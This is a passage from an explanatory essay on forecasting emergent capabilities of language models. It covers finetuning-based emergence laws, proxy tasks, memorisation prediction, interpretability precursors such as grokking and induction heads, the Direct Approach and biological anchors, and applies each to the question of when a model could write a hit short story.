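Nobody can observe E directly, so Snell and colleagues substituted the second formula into the first and fitted all the constants, including k, α and C, to the scores at once. They gave more weight to scores from small amounts of data, which are closest to the prompting case.

Some invented values show how the extrapolation works. With k = 0.01, α = 2, C = 1.80 and natural logarithms, the law gives:

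| Examples | Loss at which scores begin to rise |
|---|---|
| 7,500 | 2.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.28 |
| 100 | 2.01 |
| 5 (in the prompt) | 1.83 |

Suppose the small model finishes training with a loss of 1.95. Its saved copies pass through the first three values, so the forecaster can see those turns, but it never reaches the fourth, 1.83. The forecaster uses the law to predict that value, then uses a scaling law to estimate the size of a model that would reach it. This method can't be extended to prompts with no examples, because zero has no logarithm.

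Finetuning can also raise a score without teaching the skill. For example, a model that always gives the most common answer in GSM8K's training set gets 2.6% of the test questions right. Snell and colleagues therefore added a constant to the formula to separate such gains from emergence.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Snell and colleagues fitted the law only to copies of the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored at or near chance on all four tests when prompted. They checked the forecasts against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, which did learn the tasks during training. They then removed the most-trained small copies to see how far ahead the method still worked. The last column below gives the compute of the first model that could do the task, divided by the compute of the best model that a successful forecast needed.

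| Test | Forecast loss | Actual loss | Reach in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.9 times |

Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the actual loss, which is a generous margin. By their reading of Meta's published results, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a loss of 1.675 and the 34-billion-parameter one 1.575, so an error of 0.1 can mean a model 2.6 times too large or too small. The errors in the table are smaller than 0.1, but a reach of two to four times is not much larger than that 2.6-fold margin. The GSM8K figure also makes the method look slightly better than it was, because the forecast failed narrowly with three copies removed and succeeded with four, and they counted the later success.

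The forecasts also depended heavily on which data went into the fit. The researchers had drawn two random samples for each fraction of the finetuning examples. On CommonsenseQA, the error was 0.035 with only the second sample and 1.557 with only the first. A forecast that far off is useless, since the whole range from the 7-billion to the 70-billion Llama 2 covers only 0.25. The method's 90% range also missed the right answer, so a forecaster with only the first sample would have had no warning that the forecast was wrong. Removing the most-trained copy raised the error on the same test from 0.003 to 0.985.

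Snell and colleagues also tried the method on a harder target, a set of programming problems called APPS. All the Llama 2 models scored close to zero, and the 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16%. Finetuning again moved the turning point towards weaker models. They used the law to predict that a prompted model would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, or 225 to 830 billion under another way of estimating the uncertainty. This is their only forecast about models beyond those they had, and they could not check it. Testing it would require a larger model trained on the same text as Llama 2.

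The law is more immediately useful for comparing training data. OpenLLaMA has a second version, trained on a different mix of text. The law correctly predicted from the small models alone that the second version would begin to do well on MMLU at a higher loss than the first.

Nobody knows why finetuning moves the threshold. Snell and colleagues found that changing a model's parameters seems to matter. Even a very restricted form of finetuning moved the threshold about as far as full finetuning, but putting a trained prefix before the question, with the parameters frozen, hardly moved it. They could not tell whether finetuning speeds up a change that further pre-training would bring anyway or draws out an ability the model already has. They also warn that finetuning may help less with tasks that combine many skills.

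All of these results come from the team that proposed the method. Later papers, including *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) and *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), cite the method, but citing it doesn't independently confirm the results. Snell and colleagues say that their forecasts extrapolate by much less than the factor of 1,000 in OpenAI's programming forecast, which was for a task that small models could already do.

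### Easier tasks as a guide

Developers often want to identify the best of several training recipes before any of the resulting models has the skill they care about. *Predictable Emergent Abilities of LLMs* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2024) proposed comparing the recipes on proxy tasks, which are easier tasks related to the target skill. The target skill was tool use, in which a model calls outside programs, measured with the T-Eval benchmark.

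To choose the proxies, the researchers first collected published scores of existing models on a range of tests. They counted a test as relevant if the models that rank high on it also rank high on tool use. The most relevant tests were mainly of reasoning and problem solving. The choice was not very stable, since only about half to two thirds of the ten most relevant tests remained in the top ten when the researchers repeated the ranking with random subsets of the models.

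Small models can't do the hardest of these tests either, so the researchers used six multiple-choice tests that small models can at least attempt, five of them in Chinese. They checked whether scores on each test depend on the training recipe or mostly on luck. They trained three models with 1.8 billion parameters on the same text in different orders, and five more on text from different sources. For each test, they divided the variance among the five by the variance among the three. The ratio was 57 for a Chinese reading-comprehension test and 0.88 for a test of logical inference, so luck affected the logical inference scores more than the data did. The forecast for a recipe is a weighted average of its scores on these tests, with more weight on relevant and stable tests.

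Zhang and colleagues compared five recipes, which makes ten pairs. The proxies misordered one pair, while ranking by loss misordered four. However, six of the pairs appear to compare a model trained on 3.6 trillion tokens with one trained on 500 billion, so the better model in those pairs is easy to guess.

*Predicting Emergent Tool Use in LLMs Before It Emerges* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, fairer test, which trained models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters under six recipes each, all on about the same amount of text. The six recipes form 15 pairs at each size. The proxies misordered none of these pairs for the smaller model and one for the larger, while extrapolating a scaling law misordered ten for each. Guessing would misorder 7.5 on average. After 500 billion of the 3.6 trillion tokens, the proxies misordered three pairs for the larger model. In all three, the two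 runs differed only in their learning-rate schedules, which had not yet diverged, so no measurement could have distinguished them.

These results help in choosing a recipe, but a ranking doesn't show at what scale tool use will appear. The method also needs existing models that differ in tool use, because it uses their scores to judge how relevant each proxy is. It could not have found proxies for a skill that no model had. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes a related study by Ye and colleagues, who found emergent abilities harder to predict than others but not entirely unpredictable. Their predictions got worse when both the model family and the task were new.

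Patel and colleagues use expert solutions to the target task itself, so they don't need a proxy task. They give the model an expert's solution and record, at each token, how well it predicts the expert's next step, for example whether the right token is among its five most likely. A model that cannot solve a problem may still predict the right step when given the earlier ones. Combinations of such measures ranked the 18 models on the six hard tests with an average correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for ordinary loss. During training, they also predicted scores across an 18-fold range of compute with roughly half the error of forecasts from loss or compute. As with proxy tasks, the researchers needed some real scores to choose the combination, but not scores on the test they were predicting.

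### What small runs miss

Small models can also mislead a forecaster when nobody disputes the scoring. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) examines whether small runs can be used to predict which passages a large model will memorise. A developer would want to know this before training on text that contains, say, patients' names. The paper counts a passage as memorised if the model, given 32 tokens of it, produces the next 32 exactly as they appear in the training text.

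"Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models" uses the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same text in the same order. It takes the passages memorised by each smaller model, and by each partly trained copy of the 12-billion-parameter model, as a prediction of what the fully trained 12-billion-parameter model would memorise. Precision is the share of the predicted passages that the fully trained model did memorise. Recall is the share of the passages memorised by the fully trained model that were predicted.

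| Forecasting model | Share of the full compute | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 0.6% | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| 1.4 billion parameters | 12% | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| 6.9 billion parameters | 58% | 88.4% | 79.5% |
| 12 billion, early in training | 16% | 91.8% | 50.0% |
| 12 billion, late in training | 86% | 94.3% | 91.6% |

If a small model memorises a passage, the large one almost certainly will. But if the small model doesn't, the large one still might, so a small run can't reassure a developer that private data won't leak. Even a model trained with more than half the compute misses a fifth of the passages the large one memorises. Biderman and colleagues advise against using small runs to check for this. An earlier draft of their paper greatly overstated recall for partly trained copies of the large model because of an error in the analysis code.

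*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that prediction is possible much earlier in a run. Much of the memorisation in Pythia happens in the first 20,000 of 143,000 training steps, and a test that requires 32 correct tokens in a row is slow to detect it. Counting correct tokens individually detects it sooner. Developers can use this to stop a run early, but not to predict memorisation before training starts.

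### Applying the finetuning method to a hit story

To forecast Joubert's hit short story with the emergence law, a developer would finetune small models to write hit stories and look for the loss at which they begin to succeed. The developer has the models and can measure their loss, but the hit story meets almost none of the other requirements. GSM8K meets all of them, and a narrower skill, such as writing in one author's style, falls in between.

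| Requirement | GSM8K | Hit short story | One author's style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | thousands of worked solutions | past hits and failures, matched to their moment | hundreds of passages by the author |
| Score | compare the final number | readership after publication | a program guesses which of ten authors wrote the passage |
| Chance baseline | close to zero | unknown | about 10% |

We can collect past hits, but most failures are missing because editors reject most stories before the public sees them. A published story may also have failed because few people heard of it. A judge that scores a model's stories has to learn to tell successes from failures, although the model itself can learn to write from successes alone.

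The largest gap is in how to score the models. For MMLU, Snell and colleagues finetuned six copies of the small model on 13 sets of examples each, which makes 78 models to test. If one ordinary story in 10,000 becomes a hit, publishing 100 stories from each model would produce about one hit among 7,800 stories. To detect that one model had doubled its hit rate, the developer would need to publish tens of thousands of stories from that model alone, which would change what the public wants to read.

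The developer would need a baseline to interpret any hits, because a model whose stories appear in a famous magazine will have more hits than one whose equally good stories appear on an unknown website. Finetuning would also teach the themes that were popular in the training years, much as it teaches the most common answer on GSM8K. The law marks only the point where scores begin to rise, whereas Joubert's standard, a hit every year, is at the other end of the curve.

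The other two methods also fail. Zhang and colleagues' method would need models that already differ in how often they write hits. Patel and colleagues' method would need expert solutions. Past hits could serve as these, but a model may predict a famous story well because it has memorised it. Using only stories published after the model's training data ends would avoid this, but the measure would then show how well the model follows a hit that someone else has written, rather than how well it can choose what to write next.

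A developer could carry out the whole procedure for one author's style. Researchers have already finetuned models on individual novelists' works, so suitable data exist. Suppose small models given five passages by an author write prose that the program assigns to that author only 10% of the time, and finetuned small models do better. The emergence law would then give the loss at which a prompted model should begin to beat 10%, and a scaling law would convert that loss into a model size. This would forecast only the ability to imitate the author's style. The program would have to ignore clues such as characters' names, which a model can copy without learning the style.

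## Signs inside the network that precede a capability

Finetuning and the other methods described so far judge a model by its outputs. Researchers can also look inside a network while it trains, and they have found that it sometimes develops the mechanisms for a task well before its answers improve. A measurement of those mechanisms can then serve as a precursor, an early sign of the capability. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which is the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it.

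### Grokking

Grokking is a sudden improvement on new cases long after a network has memorised its training examples. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied it in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, using addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 makes 7. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got all the training pairs right but failed on the others. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

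Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights how the finished network adds. It turns each number into an angle on a circle, so adding two numbers means adding two angles. It does this at five different frequencies. At frequency 14, for example, each step of 1 is 14/113 of a full turn. To add a and b, the network gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right), \qquad k = 14, 35, 41, 42, 52$$

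Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. Since 14 × 8 = 112, an answer that is wrong by 8 is almost a full turn away at frequency 14 and scores 0.998. If all five frequencies count equally, that wrong answer scores about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right one.

Because the researchers knew the method, they could measure how much of it was present at each stage of training. They calculated the test loss after keeping only the five frequencies in the network's output, and the training loss after removing only those five. When this training loss rises, the network is relying less on memorised answers and more on the general method.

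| Epochs | Loss using only the five frequencies | Training loss without them | Ordinary test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | high | falls | high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | begins to fall | rises | high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

The network built the general method during 8,000 epochs in which its test loss showed no sign of it. The test loss dropped only when weight decay, which constantly pushes weights towards zero, removed the memorised answers. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks never grokked. With enough training data, the delay disappeared. How long a finished circuit stays hidden therefore depends on the training setup.

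Nobody could have used these two measurements to forecast the change, because they depend on five frequencies taken from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues also tracked how far the weights were concentrated on a few frequencies. This measure doesn't require knowing which frequencies those are, but it rose sharply only in the last of the three periods. The researchers write that they have no general way to predict when the change will come, and that their measures are specific to small networks on one task.

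Even a small change of task can require a different measure. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that one measure tracks grokking well for modular addition and another does for multiplication. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also describes earlier work in which changing the training settings led networks to learn different circuits for the same addition task.

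### Induction heads and the part that forms first

Language models are a more useful case because researchers know a circuit that nearly all of them learn and the order in which its parts form. Attention consists of many units called heads, each of which picks out earlier positions in the text and copies information from them. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of heads that together continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

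Suppose a story mentions "Captain Orlova" and the word "Captain" appears again a page later. A previous-token head has already copied into the position of "Orlova" the information that the token before it was "Captain". An induction head uses this information to find "Orlova" and makes it more probable as the next token. The circuit works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, so the name doesn't need to have appeared in training.

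Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 models of up to 13 billion parameters through training. In models with two or more layers, induction heads formed abruptly, mostly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. At the same time, the models became much better at using earlier text. Before the change, their loss on the 500th token of a passage was less than 0.15 lower than on the 50th, and afterwards it was about 0.4 lower. The change also made some predictions worse. The opening of a Harry Potter book mentions "Mrs Dursley" twice and then "Mrs Potter", and the models became more likely to expect "Dursley" after the third "Mrs".

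One-layer models never went through this change, because the induction head needs information that an earlier layer provides. To test this explanation, the researchers changed the architecture so that a single head could also use the preceding token. One-layer models then learned the skill, and two-layer models learned it sooner. In small models without the usual blocks of neurons between attention layers, switching off the induction heads removed almost all the benefit of earlier text. The researchers had no such test for the large models, where the evidence is only that the two changes happen together.

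The circuit is also only one of the ways models copy text. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found other heads that copy whole words and their meanings. When they disabled the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly. A sign that predicts literal copying may therefore be of little use for predicting translation or the ability to learn a task from a few examples.

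### A forecast from the training settings

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, asked whether a developer could predict when induction heads will form before training begins. They used two settings that developers choose in advance. The context size C is the number of tokens in each passage the model reads, and the batch size B is the number of passages it processes before each update of its parameters. They trained models of 50 to 350 million parameters on up to a billion tokens of web text, varied the two settings, and added existing models of up to 7 billion parameters. The number of updates U before induction heads appear was approximately

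$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

The constant in the numerator is about 574,000. Model size made no significant difference, so the researchers left it out. Multiplying U by the number of tokens in each update, B × C, gives the amount of training text:

| Passages per update | Tokens per passage | Updates needed | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 27 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
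| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 170 million |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 390 | 820 million |

When each update uses more tokens, the change happens after fewer updates but more total tokens. The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. Part of that agreement is automatic, because both numbers are a count of updates multiplied by the same B × C, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million. The researchers repeated six of the combinations with two more seeds each and found little variation.

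The last row of the table has the settings of the Pythia models, which allows a rough check. Howe examined saved copies of five Pythia models and found no induction heads after 1.07 billion tokens and strong ones after 2.1 billion. The equation's prediction of 820 million tokens is therefore too early by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6. Some of the difference may come from how each study defines the start of the change, but a high correlation over such a wide range of settings allows errors of this size. The equation was right about model size, since all five models changed between the same two copies.

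Aoyama and colleagues also looked at whether induction heads form at all, which depends on the text. They measured how often a token returns within a passage (frequency) and how often the same token then follows it as before (reliability). They trained 60 small models on artificial text with different combinations of the two and fitted a boundary:

$$\text{reliability needed} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

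If half the tokens are repeats, the pattern has to hold only about 20% of the time for induction heads to form, but if 1% are repeats, it has to hold about 89% of the time. Below these thresholds, copying the earlier pattern helps too rarely for training to produce the heads. When the researchers generated text in which no token depended on the one before it, the heads didn't form even with frequent and reliable repeats.

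Unlike forecasts that use measurements from the run itself, this one can be made before training, from only two settings and some statistics of the text. But the researchers could fit the equation only because small models learn the skill and a short program can detect it. They also note that another team, using a task of recalling paired items, found that longer passages delay the skill instead of bringing it forward. The exponents probably need to be refitted for each capability.

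### Thirty runs with different seeds

The equation gives the same answer for all runs with the same settings, so it cannot explain why one seed learns to copy more than a thousand steps before another. Howe's 2026 preprint examines those differences. It has a single author, studies very small models, and apparently has not been peer reviewed. Howe ran all the experiments on one consumer graphics card, so other researchers could repeat them cheaply.

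Howe uses the previous-token head as a warning sign. The program raises an alarm when a first-layer head puts at least 10% of its attention on the preceding token. Howe counts the capability as acquired when repetition lowers the model's loss by at least 2 in two consecutive tests. Howe also trained 15 models that could not learn the capability, so any alarm in them would be false. Ten were trained on a version of the language without repetition, and five had only one layer.

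In all 30 ordinary runs, the alarm came before the capability, with a median gap of 975 steps, about 15% of the training up to that point. The rank correlation between the two times was 0.977, so runs with earlier alarms almost always learned to copy earlier. None of the 15 blocked runs set off an alarm.

Howe found a loss level whose crossing time also had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the arrival of the skill across runs. But it gave a median notice of only 50 steps, because the loss falls when the model is already learning to copy. Howe reports both the correlation and the median notice for every forecast because a high correlation alone doesn't show that a signal changes before the model starts learning the skill.

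To turn the alarm into a forecast, Howe used 15 of the runs to set a range, from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. Howe then fixed the rule in a public record before training new models and scored it once on each new group. After later experiments, Howe replaced the fixed number of steps with a proportion and tested that too:

| Test | Arrivals inside the forecast range | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
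| The other 15 of the original runs | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Wider model, less repetition in the text | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| A new artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New learning rate, proportional rule | 5 of 5 | none |

The reason for the new rule was the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. When Howe halved it, the gap between alarm and capability grew by a factor of 2.27, and halving the batch size had almost the same effect. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm came at a median of 84% of the way to the capability's arrival, so the arrival time is about 1.19 times the alarm time. An alarm at step 5,000 gives a forecast of about step 5,950, with a range from 5,550 to 6,800.

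That range is wide, covering nearly everything Howe had seen in the 80 runs, and five new runs are a weak test of it. A rule that was right only 70% of the time would pass five out of five about one time in six. The main strength of the tests is that Howe fixed each prediction in advance and also reported the failures, but the public record is Howe's own code repository, and no outside body registered the predictions.

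### False alarms

In the original language, a previous-token head is useful only for copying repeated text, so it forms only in models that can learn to copy. Howe then designed a language in which the next token depends partly on the token before the current one, so the head is useful even if the text never repeats. Howe used this language to train ten models that could not learn to copy, and the alarm went off in all ten.

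Howe repaired the rule by requiring both the previous-token head and a slight improvement in the model's copying in the same test. The improvement alone was also unreliable, appearing too early in two of the ten runs that learned to copy. Together, the two signs gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In the ten normal runs, they correctly predicted the order in which the runs learned to copy, with a median warning of 1,900 steps. Requiring both signs in the same test gave no false alarms across all 33 blocked runs in the preprint, though the true rate could still be as high as about 9%.

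The episode shows why one component of a circuit is weak evidence that the whole circuit will follow. Training builds a component if it lowers the loss for any reason. A developer who sees the component needs to know what other uses it could have, and in a model trained on ordinary text, almost any component could have many.

In Howe's experiments on 466 grokking runs, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median of 10,400 steps' notice, about 60% of the grokking delay, when the training recipe stayed the same. That notice disappeared on runs with an altered recipe, because the new recipe changed the signals that had suppressed false alarms. Another method, which needed no knowledge of the task, at first seemed to give 34,200 steps' notice, but further tests showed that it was mostly detecting Howe's changes to the training rather than the approaching capability.

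### What the signs cannot yet do

Most capabilities have no known precursor. Researchers found the precursor for induction heads by taking apart a circuit they could describe completely, and Howe accepts that finding others is a job for interpretability research. Barez and colleagues write that methods for explaining networks have lagged behind what networks can do, and that the gap may widen as models grow. Some skills may not have a small circuit to take apart. If a model does arithmetic with many partial rules, as Nikankin and colleagues found, the appearance of one rule predicts only a few more correct answers.

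Knowing what the model is still missing would also help. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* describes how inserting attention patterns from a copy of the model saved later in training into an earlier copy brings out the skill early, which identifies the missing part. But a developer can run this experiment only after the later copy has learned the skill.

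Howe could measure how reliable an alarm was by training dozens of models, some of them unable to learn the skill. A frontier developer usually trains only one model of a given size, so it has no other runs from which to measure how often an alarm is wrong. Howe suggests that developers also train models with whatever the skill requires deliberately removed, and argues that this is possible in principle at any scale. At full size, each of these models would cost about as much as the real one. If developers used small models instead, they would have to assume that an alarm tuned on them works on a large one, even though Howe's rules had to be recalibrated after much smaller changes.

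Most of these signs appear only during training, and they may appear only shortly before the capability does. Olsson and colleagues estimate that induction heads form 1 to 2% of the way through a large model's training. If Howe's proportion held at that scale, the warning in a 90-day run would come only about three to seven hours before the skill, which is enough time to save a copy of the model and start some tests.

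A developer could try to predict a capability before training by measuring its precursors in a series of small finished models. If the strength of a component grew steadily with model size, and the skill appeared whenever the component reached a certain strength, extending the curve would predict the size at which a larger model would acquire the skill. This forecast could fail because a model can have the component without ever learning the skill, as would have happened in the blocked runs in Howe's second language.

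### A precursor of literary success

To forecast when a model will be able to write a hit short story, a developer would need to identify a component that such a model has and that forms before the ability does. It could be a circuit that tracks an unresolved event, such as a gun mentioned on the first page, and makes the story more likely to return to it near the end. It could also be a representation of how a reader would feel at each point in the story, or of what people are worried or excited about now rather than in earlier years.

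Researchers could look for each of these. For the gun, they could write pairs of stories that differ only in whether the first page mentions it, and measure how much the mention raises the gun's probability on the last page. They could then find the heads responsible and record when they form. This would be a reasonable way to study how models learn to plan a plot. But the circuit would also help a model predict the next token of any detective novel, so training would build it whether or not the model was ever going to write a hit. It would be the same kind of false alarm as the previous-token head in Howe's second language.

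Howe could repair the rule by adding another sign, a slight improvement in copying that a program could measure at every test. For hit stories, the equivalent would be a slight rise in the success rate of the model's stories, but a developer could not publish nearly enough stories during a training run to detect it.

Researchers also worked out both circuits in this section from networks that already had the skill. Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies to look for because they had the finished network. No model has written a hit every year, so there is no finished network to examine for that skill. Some human authors have had several hits, but we can't inspect their methods as we can a network's weights, and their accounts of how they work would suggest only what to look for.

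Exposing false alarms would also require a comparison model whose stories are competent but never become popular, and nobody knows what to remove from the training text to produce one. Howe prevented copying by removing repetition from the text. Removing all fiction would prevent a model from writing hits, but the model would then be unable to write any story, so the comparison would only reveal signs of storytelling.

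## Forecasting from human reference points, trends and expert judgement

Some forecasters use evidence from outside a network rather than signs inside it. They compare a model's writing with people's, compare its training with the computation in a human brain, extend a trend in past results, or ask experts to predict a date. These approaches don't require an algorithm for the task.

### How long a model can pass for a person

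*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) proposed a method that Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach. It converts a model's loss into the length of text the model can write before a judge recognises that a machine wrote it.

A perfect judge would know how likely a person and the model each are to write any given token next. The judge starts with even odds that the writer is a person and updates them after every token. If a person would write the next token 2% of the time and the model 1% of the time, that token doubles the odds that the writer is a person. Some tokens move the odds the wrong way, but over a long text they tend towards the right answer.

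The average drift per token is the difference between the model's loss, L, and the entropy of human text, H, which is the loss of a perfect predictor. Both are averages of the negative logarithm of a probability, so subtracting one from the other leaves the average logarithm of the ratio the judge uses. The number of tokens the judge needs is then roughly

$$T \approx \frac{\ln(\text{odds required})}{L - H}$$

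The loss is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. At a gap of 0.01 nats, each token multiplies the odds by about 1.01 on average, so the judge needs ln(100)/0.01, or about 460 tokens, to reach odds of 100 to 1. At a gap of 0.005 the judge needs about 920, so halving the gap doubles the length. Strictly, L − H is the evidence per token when a person wrote the text. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024), an essay that explains the method, uses the same figure for machine-written text when the model is close to human.

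Real judges don't know these probabilities. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human judge updates in the same direction as the perfect judge, but more slowly by a constant factor, which they call the slowdown. A judge with a slowdown of 10 needs ten times as many tokens as the perfect judge. The first row below uses the gap of 0.246 that the published scaling law gives for Chinchilla, and the other rows use the two gaps above.

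| Gap (nats per token) | Perfect judge | Slowdown of 10 | Slowdown of 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.246 | 19 tokens | 190 | 990 |
| 0.01 | 460 | 4,600 | 24,400 |
| 0.005 | 920 | 9,200 | 48,800 |

The slowdown of 53 is the median of the distribution that Epoch AI used in an online version of the model. The distribution came from a poll of Epoch's staff, who put the 15th percentile at about 10 and the 85th at 290. Liu instead estimated the slowdown from data. In a 2023 online game, people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a program. They were right 60 to 70% of the time after reading perhaps 30 to 50 tokens, which works out to 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. Liu estimated that a perfect judge of GPT-4 would get 0.14 nats per token, which implies a slowdown between 5 and 14. But the game used several models, and Liu had a compute estimate for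 only one.

### From a length of text to an amount of compute

To turn this into a forecast, forecasters have to decide how many tokens a model must write while passing for a person before it counts as competent. Barnett and Besiroglu were interested in transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution's, and chose scientific research as the task. Epoch AI put the average paper at about 5,600 tokens and used a range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens.

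The required gap is the slowdown times the logarithm of the odds, divided by the length. For 5,600 tokens, odds of 100 to 1 and a slowdown of 10, it is 0.0082 nats. Liu simplifies the scaling law, for a developer who divides compute well between parameters and data, to

$$L - H = \frac{1070}{C^{0.154}}$$

where C is the training compute in operations. Solving for C gives about 10^33 operations, tens of millions of times Liu's estimate for GPT-4. With a slowdown of 53 the gap can be 0.044, and the answer falls to about 3 × 10^28. A judge who is about five times slower therefore lowers the requirement roughly 50,000-fold. Nobody has measured the slowdown well, so the forecast depends heavily on a number that came from a poll.

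The result is an upper bound on the compute needed. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a model nobody can tell from an expert is at least as competent as one, but they point out that a competent model need not resemble an expert. A program can play Go very well in a style that no person would mistake for a human's. Likewise, a model might do good research without writing like a scientist, and need less compute. Epoch AI allowed for this by multiplying the number of powers of ten between 10^25 operations and the estimated requirement by five sevenths, so that 10^32 becomes 10^30.

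Liu and Epoch AI reached very different conclusions from the same formula. Liu calculated that training a model to write a convincing 4,000-word paper would take about two billion times GPT-4's compute and cost 200 years of world output, and inferred that the first human-level system would not be a scaled-up GPT. Epoch AI's median date for transformative AI was 2029, with a 10th to 90th percentile range of 2025 to 2084. Liu's calculation kept costs at GPT-4's level, whereas Epoch AI assumed that chips and algorithms would keep improving and budgets would keep growing. Epoch AI also used a higher slowdown and a reduced requirement.

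### Objections to the Direct Approach

The method needs the entropy of human text, and its only estimate is E, the floor that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their training runs. Nuño Sempere, in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, calls this floor a "dangling parameter" because researchers can estimate it only along with the law's other constants. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues raised the floor from 1.69 to 1.82, a change of more than ten times the gap of 0.01 in the example above. The standard error of the new value, 0.03, is three times that gap. If a model has a measured loss of 1.83, a perfect judge needs about 34 tokens to recognise it with the old floor and about 360 with the new one.

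The floor is the lowest loss that one family of models would reach on one body of text. Another architecture might go lower, so the floor may not be the entropy of text. Liu converted the original value to 0.54 bits per character, well below other estimates for English, which cluster around 0.8. Most of those estimates are upper limits, though, and the conversion depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. Barnett accepted in discussion that a model of this kind might never reach the true entropy, partly because it can process only a limited amount of text at once. But he argued that the floor should approach the entropy if the family of models is flexible enough.

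A small error of this sort matters a great deal over long texts. If the true entropy is 0.05 nats below the floor, a perfect judge will recognise any model in that family within about 90 tokens, however large the model is. The forecast that a big enough model can pass for a person over any length would then be wrong.

Sempere also doubts the slowdown. People who knew they were updating too slowly could correct for it, and he thinks judges are more likely to misread some of the evidence than to underweight all of it by a constant factor. A model might also write like a person for pages and then make one obvious mistake, as image generators did with hands, so a per-token average poorly predicts when a judge will notice. In response to doubts of this kind, Barnett and Besiroglu propose having judges read text a word at a time and stop when they are 90% sure of its source, and checking whether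 the method gives a sensible compute bound for tic-tac-toe, chess and Go. They had not run these tests when they published.

The most damaging objection for Joubert's question is that the method rewards typical human writing, and hits are rare. If one story in 10,000 becomes a hit, a perfect imitation of human authors will write one hit in 10,000 stories. A model could imitate people in every respect except that it never writes a hit. Each of its stories would then raise the odds that the author is a machine by a factor of only 10,000/9,999, and even a judge who recognised every hit on sight would have to read about 46,000 of the model's stories to reach odds of 100 to 1. The model could therefore pass for a person over millions of tokens without being able to write a hit.

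A developer could instead ask for a model whose writing nobody can distinguish from that of people who write hits. That would require a scaling law for hits alone, and there are too few hits to fit one. Barnett and Besiroglu also assume that language is stationary, meaning that its probabilities are the same whenever the judge starts reading, though they acknowledge that this is only an approximation. It may be good enough for grammar, but not for public mood.

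### The human brain as a yardstick

An older method compares a model's training with the computation that produced human intelligence. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", which Epoch AI later summarised, asked how much compute a transformative model would need with the algorithms of 2020. She gave six answers and a weight to each:

| Anchor | Median compute (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
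| A human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Network the size of a brain, short tasks | 10^32 | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Network the size of a brain, medium tasks | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Network the size of a brain, long tasks | 10^37 | 20% |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. Task length here means how much experience is needed to tell whether a change has made a model better or worse, which ranges from seconds to years. Cotra combined the anchors with forecasts of chip prices, spending and algorithms, and got a median date of about 2050.

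Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, reports that her inputs for spending and chip prices were close, but her estimate of algorithmic progress was far too low. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, while the later estimate was 200%. She also didn't account for developers running their training for longer. Effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she assumed.

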